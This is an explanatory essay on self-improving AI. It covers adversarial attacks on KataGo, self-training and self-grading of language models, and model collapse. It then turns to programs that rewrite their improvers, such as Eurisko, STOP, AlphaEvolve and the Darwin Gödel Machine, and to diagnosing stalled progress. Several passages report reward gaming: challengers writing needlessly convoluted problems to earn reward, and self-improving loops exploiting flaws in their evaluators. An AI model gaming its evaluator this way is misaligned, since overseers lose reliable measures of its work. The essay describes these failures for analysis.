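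In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close real self-play comes by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained opponents, called adversaries, that played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters.

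The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo with KataGo's search switched off, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked this tactic and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 percent even when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. Its training used less than 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

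Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but neither was good at Go and both lost to human amateurs. Human experts could also learn the ring attack and use it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo had learned from games between players with the same habits, and such players seldom built the positions in which it blundered. The rules, which served as the evaluator, would have scored every lost ring as a loss, but even a perfect evaluator can correct only the mistakes that come up in training.

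KataGo's developer responded by adding training games that started from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. After the extra training, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further against the defended program, using 8 percent as much computation as the defence required, the adversary won 92 percent of games.

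The second defence Tseng and colleagues tried was an arms race. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95 percent of the time. But after the last round, a newly trained adversary with less than 5 percent of KataGo's computation still won 81 percent of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. It used another version of the ring attack. The third defence, giving KataGo a different type of network, also failed, which led them to suspect that self-play itself caused the weakness.

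A program can therefore become stronger on average without becoming more reliable. KataGo's rating accurately measured how it would do against most opponents, and it kept rising while the weakness remained. Each of the nine rounds of the arms race also improved KataGo, but mostly against attacks it had already met. These results show that a program can improve for a very long time without correcting a mistake that amateurs easily learn to avoid, but they don't show that self-play stops producing stronger players.

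### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

Language models have no equivalent of the rules of Go for most of what they do. But some questions have known answers, and *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used them to let a model learn from its own reasoning. The method starts with a language model, a large set of these questions, and about ten worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, train the model on it, and repeat the process with the improved model.

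This loop stops improving the model once the model can't solve any new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it gets wrong. To postpone this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each failed question and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained the model on this reasoning as if it had been produced without one.

The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which at first got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5 percent of sums of one to five digits right, compared with 76.3 percent for a version trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning steps. On a test of everyday knowledge, the method raised accuracy from 36.6 percent to 72.5 percent, just short of the 73.0 percent reached by a model thirty times larger. The researchers ran the loop until performance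 stopped rising and reported the best result. People score 89 percent on the same test, so the gains stopped before the model reached human accuracy.

An answer key is also a weaker check than the rules of Go. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right one time in five, and when it is, the bad reasoning behind it passes the filter. STaR is old by the standards of current models, but the July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues still describes its recipe as the backbone of this kind of training. Later methods score individual steps to catch lucky guesses, or use feedback to repair failed attempts that STaR would have discarded.

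### When the model is its own judge

Many tasks, such as explaining a medical leaflet or drafting a letter, have no answer key. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. In each later round of training, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each out of five points. It was then trained to be more likely to produce answers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to produce ones like the lowest.

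Another model, GPT-4, rated the system's answer higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9 percent of the time after the round on human data, 15.4 percent after the first self-graded round and 20.4 percent after the second. The system also became a better grader, as its rankings agreed more often with human ones. Better grading could make the next round more productive, so this was a small example of a system getting better at improving itself.

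The model gained 5.4 and 5.1 points in two self-graded rounds, which is little evidence of where the process ends. Yuan and colleagues expected it to level off. The gains also didn't extend to mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers concluded that their training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge. Experts still disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever adds ability that the original model lacked.

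A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), ran the process for longer, with four rounds on a newer and smaller model, Llama 3 8B. The last round added only 0.6 points. A second version, in which the model also graded its own gradings and trained on the result, gained about 4 points in the fourth round. In a similar experiment in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the model's own grading helped for two rounds and hurt in the third. The researchers used the same prompts every time and suspected that fresh prompts would have reduced the damage.

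| Experiment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading, Llama 2 70B (Yuan and colleagues) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | not run |
| Self-grading, Llama 3 8B (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-grading plus grading of the grades, Llama 3 8B (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Self-grading with fixed prompts, Llama 3 8B (*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*) | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | not run |

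The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. They are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the starting models and scoring details differ. In Yuan and colleagues' row, round 1 is the training on human data. The second and third rows are the most informative because only the grading changed between them. Better grading delayed the flattening by at least a round, but four rounds are too few to tell how long the delay would last.

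Some other methods are limited by design. SPIN, from 2024, trains a model to tell human-written answers from its own earlier ones and to write more like the humans. Once it can't tell the two apart, it has nothing left to learn. *SPACE* (2025) found that most of the gains from such methods came in the first two rounds and that SPIN got worse after its peak. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes six rounds of a related method on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Scores rose for three rounds and then levelled off, and the researchers concluded that self-play methods can't bootstrap infinitely. Their evidence supports this for methods that imitate a fixed set of human answers, but not for self-play in general, since AlphaGo Zero had no such target.

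### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own answers only if it has some way to tell the good ones from the bad. When the model does the checking itself, researchers call the gain the generation-verification gap, which is the quality of the answers it approves minus the quality of all its answers.

A simple calculation shows how the gap behaves. Suppose a fraction q of the model's answers are correct, and that it approves a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Among the approved answers, the correct fraction is qa / (qa + (1 − q)b), so the gap is

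q(1 − q)(a − b) / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The gap is positive only when a is larger than b, meaning the model approves correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it approves both equally often, filtering doesn't change the share of correct answers. If it approves wrong answers more often, training on the approved answers makes it worse.

A model might, for example, answer 60 percent of questions correctly and approve 90 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. About 82 percent of the approved answers would then be correct. If training raises the model's accuracy to that level, the first round gains 22 percentage points. But the remaining wrong answers will tend to be ones the model mistakenly approved. If it now approves 80 percent of its wrong answers, the next round raises accuracy only to about 83.5 percent, so progress nearly stops while about a sixth of the answers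 are still wrong.

Yuda Song and colleagues measured the gap for many models in *Mind the Gap* (2024). One test used grade-school mathematics problems and the Qwen 1.5 models. When the models made a quick choice between correct and incorrect, the relative gap rose from −1.6 percent for the smallest model to 7.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, then fell to −6.1 percent at 14 billion and rose again to 4.6 percent at 72 billion. Asking the 14-billion model for reasoning and a score instead raised its gap to 1.7 percent. A larger model therefore isn't necessarily a better judge of its own work, and whether there is a positive gap for self-training to use can depend on how the model is asked to judge.

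The gap should be large where checking is easier than solving. A completed sudoku, for instance, is easy to check even if it took an hour to fill in. Recalling a fact is different, because a model that doesn't know someone's date of birth usually has no way to check its own guess.

Self-training can make a model more consistent without outside information. In one method, the model answers the same question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Such training "sharpens" the model towards answers it was already likely to give.

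Sharpening can produce a large gain, but only once. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. Its average score is 51. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, so its score rises to 70. Further training on agreement has no effect because the model already gives the same answer to each question every time. It also now gives 30 wrong answers with certainty, which would make them harder to correct later.

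Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on a related practice, self-criticism. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount they changed per round fell by 55 percent, and the revisions increasingly just reworded the existing text. A single check against an outside source in the third round was enough to make the models resume substantial changes.

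### Models that set their own problems

Once a model has trained on a fixed set of problems for long enough, each one is either too easy or one it can't solve. In 2025, two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, addressed this by having language models write the problems as well as solve them, so neither system needs problems written by people. One copy of a model, the challenger, proposes problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. Training rewards the challenger for problems near the limit of the solver's ability, so the difficulty should rise as the solver improves.

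Absolute Zero sets tasks about computer code and checks the solver's answers by running the code. R-Zero instead looks for agreement among the solver's own attempts. Chen and colleagues find that these methods, like self-training in general, work well when a program can check the result, as in formal theorem proving.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) accepts that in principle nothing bounds learning by self-play, but finds that existing methods for language models don't sustain it over long runs. The paper traces the plateau to the reward given to the challenger, which writes problems for the solver. This reward usually depends only on how often the solver succeeds, so the challenger can earn it by writing needlessly complicated problems, such as a simple sum buried under irrelevant conditions. The solver then fails at the rate that earns the reward but learns nothing useful.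 The paper proposes measuring progress by how many problems the solver can do from a fixed, difficult set, which the challenger can't manipulate.

Generated problems can also be less varied than they look. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero-style training often becomes unsustainable and may collapse after early gains. The usual safeguards against repetition compare new problems only with others from the same batch, so the challenger can return to old types of problem in later rounds. They also compare the wording of problems rather than the skill required. Questions about two pumps filling a tank, two painters sharing a wall and two printers sharing a job look different, but all three are solved by adding rates.

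In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two possible causes of failure, the reward for solving a problem and the gate. Most earlier work had tried to improve the reward. The gate is the rule that decides which of the challenger's problems enter the training set. Training remained stable under every reward they tried when the gate was strict, including a reward based only on the solver's agreement with itself, but none of them kept it stable without the gate.

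They also found a case where improving one part of the loop made the whole loop worse. When the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself, giving the challenger access to correct answers made training collapse faster. The correct answers led the challenger to set clean, well-formed problems, on which the solver could most quickly learn to agree with itself for the wrong reasons.

A reliable check on each answer matters a great deal, but training can still fail for other reasons. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin on training models to write code, using tests to decide whether each program was correct. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard techniques for keeping a model close to its earlier state didn't prevent the collapse.

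*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) offers a more general explanation. It argues that a closed loop can't add information on its own, and finds that training after the useful information has run out only teaches the model to copy itself. AlphaGo Zero is consistent with this, even though it became a superhuman player from nothing but the rules. The rules already determine the best move in every position, but there is no practical way to work it out from them directly, so the program needed millions of games of computation to learn strong moves.

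Information can exist in principle without being usable by a learner with limited computing power. Self-play makes such information usable when rules settle the answer. A model that generates a claim about history and then judges whether it is true has no such rules to apply. More computation may help it find a contradiction, but it won't reveal what happened.

### Model collapse and original data

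Training a model on its own output can also erase what it learned earlier. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model learns only from the previous generation's output, rare material disappears first and the output eventually degenerates, a process called model collapse.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a rare word appears once in a text of 1,000 words. A model learns every word's frequency exactly and writes a new 1,000-word text by drawing words at random with those frequencies. The probability that the rare word never appears in the new text is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If it doesn't appear, a second model trained only on that text can't produce it. If each model trains only on the previous model's text, the probability that the word is lost rises to about 53 percent after two generations, 73 percent after five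 and 84 percent after ten. A word that makes up a tenth of the original text is almost certain to survive.

The same process affects rare facts, unusual styles and uncommon ways of solving a problem. Each generation looks nearly as good as the last on typical material, so a test of common cases would show little of the loss. Real models also make systematic errors that later generations inherit, so quality can fall faster than in this example.

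Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, argued that collapse depends on discarding the original data. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites their work among studies showing that mixing in or accumulating real data can stabilise the process. Suppose each generation in the example learns from the original 1,000 words plus everything written since. There is only about a 5 percent chance that ten new texts in a row would leave out the rare word. Even then, it would make up 1 word in 11,000, and the next model could still learn it.

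Their argument counters the claim that training on AI-written text must ruin a model. Developers can keep the text they already have. Shumailov's experiment discarded the previous generation's data at every step, which developers don't normally do. But keeping the original data only protects what the model already knew. For the next generation to be better, something still has to separate the good new material from the bad.

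It is also unclear how far the protection extends. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Zenil that a system will degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. If so, accumulating data may not be enough, because the original text in the example is an eleventh of the total after ten rounds and its share keeps shrinking. Outside information needn't be human text, however. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and didn't collapse, because the rules of Go gave it an accurate result for each new game. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models degrade in loops with no outside input, that practical systems needn't run that way, and that nobody has yet established how much outside input they need.

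## What happens when a program rewrites the program that improves it?

AlphaGo Zero and the self-trained language models couldn't change the procedure that trained them. A smaller group of programs can rewrite part of the procedure that improves them. A higher score after a rewrite doesn't by itself show recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, because the next comparable improvement may take as much work as before.

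### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with basic concepts about sets and with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to try next and which results to pursue. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering the code of old ones. For example, its code for "a set of sets" checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" produced "a list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. In this way AM got from sets to arithmetic.

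AM then stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, adds that short Lisp programs happen to match mathematical ideas closely, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful idea. But as AM built concepts out of earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to long code seldom made sense. AM's method was working poorly long before it had exhausted mathematics. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

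Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts, so its heuristics could alter other heuristics and create new ones. The early results were terrible. Many heuristics contained more than a page of code, and changes nearly always broke them. Over about six years, Lenat divided this code among many small parts with specific purposes, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko then began to produce valid heuristics and to define new kinds of parts, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

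In one case, Eurisko took a successful heuristic that applied only when several conditions held and tried to make it more general by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, recorded how well they worked, and permanently adopted two. One of them was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. Adopting these rules changed how Eurisko improved itself, since it would avoid similar wasted experiments in future.

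Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning fleets with the losing ones, and turned the differences into design rules. Most entrants in the 1981 American tournament brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost 15 ships and destroyed 5, leaving 81 against 15. Eurisko won the tournament, and after the organisers changed the rules for 1982, it won again with a very different fleet.

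The second win is the best sign of recursive gain in Eurisko. Many of its old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general rules still held. One of them, which favoured nearly extreme solutions, quickly led to an almost defenceless ship that played a key part in the new fleet. So a rule from the first year seems to have saved work in the second. Lenat didn't compare the computing time for the two fleets, though, so how much work it saved is unknown.

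Lenat also helped Eurisko improve. During 1,300 hours of computing on the game, he checked the results about every 12 hours, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The journalist George Johnson wrote that Eurisko discovered its design principles "with some help from its inventor". Lenat put his share of the credit at about 60 percent and thought neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone.

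Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new rules specific to sets or numbers. Lenat suspected that people had already explored the subject too thoroughly, or that he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. He had also hoped Eurisko would rewrite its control code, which selected its next task. It could edit this code, but its edits always caused bugs.

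### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Eurisko kept changes that seemed to work. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The machine starts with a program for its task, a utility function that defines success, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. While it works on the task, it also searches for a proof that

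expected utility of switching to a new program now > expected utility of continuing as it is

The program switches to a new version if it finds a proof that switching now is better than waiting. The proof has to account for the chance of finding an even better program later. It also has to account for how the switch would affect all later changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that this removes the need for one procedure to improve the program, another to improve that procedure, and so on.

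A Gödel machine can replace any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. A faster search could find later improvements with less work, so recursive gain is possible in principle. But the design doesn't guarantee that a proof justifying a rewrite exists or that the machine will find one in a reasonable time, and without one the original program stays unchanged.

Researchers have built partial versions of the Gödel machine but never a complete one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. Gödel's work also implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to miss some real improvements. These results don't rule out proofs about particular changes, such as a proof that a new sorting routine always gives the same result as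 the old one in fewer steps.

The practical obstacle is more serious, because most useful changes to a modern AI system aren't like the sorting routine. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. A tool designed for a different setup could confuse the agent, even though it might seem certain to help. Proving that the tool helps would require predicting how a network with billions of parameters would respond to it on tasks that nobody has specified yet. It is much easier to add the tool and test whether the agent improves.

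### A strong model and two weaker ones

Eric Zelikman, who had led the work on STaR, tried this approach with language models. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself:

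Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the improver's score, which is the average score of its solutions to a set of tasks. An improver therefore gets a high score for being good at improving other programs.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten zeros and ones. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. The program has to work out the rule and label new strings. Average performance rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement when the language model was GPT-4, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 started ahead, at 65 percent to GPT-4's 61, but only 12 percent of its runs produced an improvement of at least 3 percent.

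GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One was to replace text at random, with a small chance of a replacement on each line. This did little harm to short solutions but damaged the improver, which was longer. Some runs also selected an improver that returned its input code unchanged, which prevented further improvement. The contrast with GPT-4 resembles von Neumann's threshold between machines that build simpler machines and machines that build better ones. The results show that the same loop can help one model and harm another, but three models on one task are too few to show where such a threshold lies.

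The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, which GPT-4 had produced in four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it.

| New task | Original improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network to cut the most links | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The string puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A text problem from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
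| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The gains are uneven, but they show that GPT-4 had made the improver better at improving programs in general. For example, it wrote improvers that kept several promising solutions at once and searched more widely when progress slowed. This is closer to recursive gain than a higher score on an ordinary test would be, although GPT-4 itself never changed. Performance didn't rise in every round of every run, and the researchers point out that an improver that is good at string puzzles isn't necessarily good at improving itself. They also thought experts could write improvers at least as good by hand.

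### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on programs that its users supply. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a form of artificial evolution. Language models alter some of the better programs in a population to make new candidates. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each candidate, and high-scoring programs become starting points for further changes. Running the code provides a reliable check, which a language model often lacks when it judges its own answers.

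AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids, of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, according to Philipp Schmid's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Larger matrices can be divided into blocks and those blocks divided again, so the saving compounds. Two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns would need about 10 percent fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

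AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs over and over, by 23 percent. The kernel is used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models. Because Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, Schmid sees this as a small version of the recursive loop, in which a model improves the code that trains it.

The loop is real but weak. One kernel takes up only part of training time, and if that part were 5 percent, a 23 percent speed-up would shorten training by about 1 percent. A faster kernel also reduces the computing time needed to train the next model, but it doesn't directly make that model better at finding faster kernels. It could do so indirectly if Google used the time saved for more training. Either way, the speed-up alone doesn't show recursive gain.

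AlphaEvolve also depends on people more than the word "evolution" suggests. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper about computing on encrypted data, explains that a programmer has to provide the instructions, the first version of the code and the evaluator. This can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve reduces the work of finding a solution once there is a good way to score one, but writing the evaluator can become the bottleneck.

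### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, rewrites its own code. It replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had it change a coding agent and then measured how well the new agent wrote software. They argued that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself, because its own design is software.

The first agent was deliberately simple. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, an agent studied records of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system tested the resulting agent and archived it if it could still edit code. Any archived agent could start another round, but the system favoured those with high scores and few descendants.

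After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. It could view and edit files more precisely, and it made several attempts at each problem and used a model to choose the best one. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 problems used during the run. On the full test it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain about a third smaller. Some loss is normal when a search picks the best of many candidates on a small test, because the winner's score is likely to be partly due to luck.

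Most of the improvement carried over to a different test and a different model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improved agent solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench problems and the original agent only 19 percent, evidently because the original agent made poor use of the newer model.

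The researchers also ran the system with parts removed, which is called an ablation. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, even after it had produced better agents. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is the closest that any experiment with these programs comes to testing recursive gain. It suggests that the improved agents made better changes than the original agent could.

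But it compared rounds without holding computation constant. An agent that makes several attempts at a problem and has a model choose between them uses more computation than one that tries once. The later rounds may therefore have used more computation than the early ones, in which case the agents didn't necessarily become more efficient at improving themselves. A better test would give early and late agents the same computing budget and ask each to improve the same program.

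The other ablation removed the archive, so each round had to build on the latest working agent. This version did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. The result doesn't show that an archive beats ordinary hill climbing, which would have returned to the best agent so far. The winning agent's history is better evidence for the archive. Two of the agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and strict hill climbing would have discarded both.

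A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. Zhang, Hu and colleagues didn't know whether a longer run would have produced further gains. The system couldn't retrain its language model or change how it chose agents from the archive. Better code around a model can make fuller use of the model's abilities, but once they are fully used, further gains require a better model.

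### Karpathy's autoresearch

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the script for training a small language model. The agent changes the script, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if it lowers the model's error on text outside the training data. This is hill climbing, except that a language model chooses which steps to try.

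The agent ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot project. According to Schmid, about 20 of the changes also worked outside the short experiments. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. If the changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6 percent. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of such systems on a personal blog, reports that the improvements also held on a model with twice as many layers.

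About one in 35 of Karpathy's experiments produced a useful change. That would be a poor rate for a human researcher who had to set up each experiment, but 700 five-minute runs take only about 58 hours. The totals don't show whether useful changes became rarer as the script improved. The company Prime Intellect later ran 10,000 trials of the same kind and beat the human baseline.

The improvement was not recursive, because the small model never replaced the agent that was improving it. By the last experiment, nanochat's script was better, but the agent was only as good at research as at the start. Autoresearch shows that a program can do a useful part of AI research. The process would become recursive if a laboratory used it to improve the training of its next agent, and that agent then did the same job with less work.

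### Newer systems

Several newer systems try to improve the improver more directly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 45 percent and its descendants score about the same, while another scores 40 percent and its descendants reach 55. A search based on the agents' own scores would favour the first, even though the second leads to better agents. This weakens the earlier assumption that the best coder is also the best at improving itself.

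Gödel Agent can change its own code while it runs, including the procedure it uses to make changes. Hyperagents, from 2026, can edit both an agent and the code that creates new agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls the two systems "fully open-ended" and credits them with gains in different fields. Schmid is more cautious about Hyperagents because it can't edit the code that scores each version, but he reports that some of its improvements, such as better ways of storing memories, also helped in later runs and on other tasks.

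Of these systems, Hyperagents is the strongest candidate for recursive gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine could only become a better coder, which might not make it a better improver, but Hyperagents can change the improver itself. An improvement to memory that helps a later run may also reduce the work needed for the next improvement. Confirming this would require comparing the computation used by earlier and later versions, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

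SIA, another 2026 system, can change the language model as well as the code around it. After each round of attempts at a task, it either rewrites the code or trains the model further. In classifying Chinese legal texts, it reached 50 percent by changing only the code and 70 percent by also training the model. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the developers measured all of SIA's gains on the tasks it had practised on. The result therefore shows that training the model can raise performance past the limit reached by improving the code alone, but not that SIA would do better on new tasks.

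Improving the code around a model has also become much cheaper. Schmid describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 improving the code around Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With the new code, Kimi K3 completed 79 of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, up from 69. The improved agent had learned, among other things, to notice when it was stuck in a loop. But the experiment didn't test whether it would be better at finding the next improvement.

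Building a whole new agent is harder. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, AI systems had a day to build a working agent from scratch, and only 5 of 39 configurations beat a simple agent built by a human engineer. The same instructions could produce a working agent on one attempt and a broken one on the next. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's helps because the system can discard a broken agent and try again from an earlier one, though the failed attempts still use computing power.

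### What the programs could not change

| Program | What it could rewrite | What stayed fixed | Best evidence that improving got easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its heuristics and how it stored them | A small core of protected code | A rule from 1981 quickly produced a ship design in 1982 |
| STOP | The improver | The language model and the score | The improver worked better on five new tasks |
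| AlphaEvolve | Programs supplied by users | The evaluator | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent | The model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents | Improved agents made better changes than the original |
| autoresearch | A training script | The agent, the time limit and the measure of error | None |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the code that creates agents | The scoring code | Some improvements helped in later runs |

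Loops like these also exploit flaws in their evaluators, which is one reason designers keep the evaluator out of the program's reach.

Schmid argues that a loop isn't truly recursive until the system can also improve its evaluator, by setting itself harder tests that it still can't cheat. He thinks no public system does this. Sunehag's definition instead requires the evaluator to stay the same from one generation to the next. Sunehag is right about measuring progress, because if a program scores 50 percent on one test and 60 percent on a test it wrote itself, the second test may be easier. But Schmid has a point about how far a loop can go, because a program that has solved every problem on a fixed test can't learn more from it.

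The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, tries to satisfy both requirements. It improves its evaluators along with its agents, but keeps the evaluators fixed within each period so that agents in the same period compete under the same evaluators. Comparing agents from different periods would still require a test that stayed the same across periods.

Even a fixed evaluator that never runs out of problems restricts what a program can discover. Lenat observed that a program testing its ideas in a simulation of Newton's physics might discover Newton's laws but not Einstein's, because nothing in the simulation would show that Newton was wrong. Autoresearch has a similar limitation because it judges every idea by a five-minute training run. The agent would discard a change that slowed learning in the first five minutes, even if it helped greatly over a month.

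## How can one tell that a method has stalled?

A method has stalled when more effort of the same kind yields no further gain on a measure that could still show one. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, and its designers didn't know whether more rounds would have brought more gains. Even if its scores had leveled off by the end, that wouldn't have settled the question. A chart of scores by date doesn't show how much effort went in or how much higher the scores could have gone.

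### Four causes of a flat line

If five yearly versions of a coding agent score 60, 75, 82, 84 and 84 percent on the same test, the method behind them may have stalled, or the test may be saturated. Saturation can happen well below 100 percent. If 15 percent of the problems have faulty answer keys, a perfect programmer would score only about 85 percent.

The developer may also have stopped adding resources. If each early version used ten times the computation of the one before, and the last version used no more than its predecessor, the flat line doesn't show what more computation would have done. Or the gains may be continuing, but with each one requiring more computation than the last. An agent that gains two points for every tenfold increase in computation gains only 0.6 of a point when its computation doubles, and random variation between tests easily hides a gain that small.

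| Cause | What to check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The method has stalled | Give it several times the computation, on tasks where people or other systems score higher | Repeated runs show no gain |
| The test is saturated | Try a harder test of the same skill, and inspect the remaining failures | The versions separate again, or the failures come from faulty questions |
| The inputs stopped growing | Plot the score against computation, data and staff time instead of the date | The score rises whenever someone adds resources |
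| Gains cost more | Plot the score against the logarithm of computation | Each tenfold increase still brings a gain |

It is hardest to distinguish a method that has stalled from one that needs more and more resources for each gain, because a larger budget might always have helped. An experimenter can only establish that a particular budget produced no improvement.

One way to track the price is to measure progress by cost. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does this for a fixed set of tasks, each done to a fixed standard:

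x = Σ φ(q) · ln(c₀(q) / c(q))

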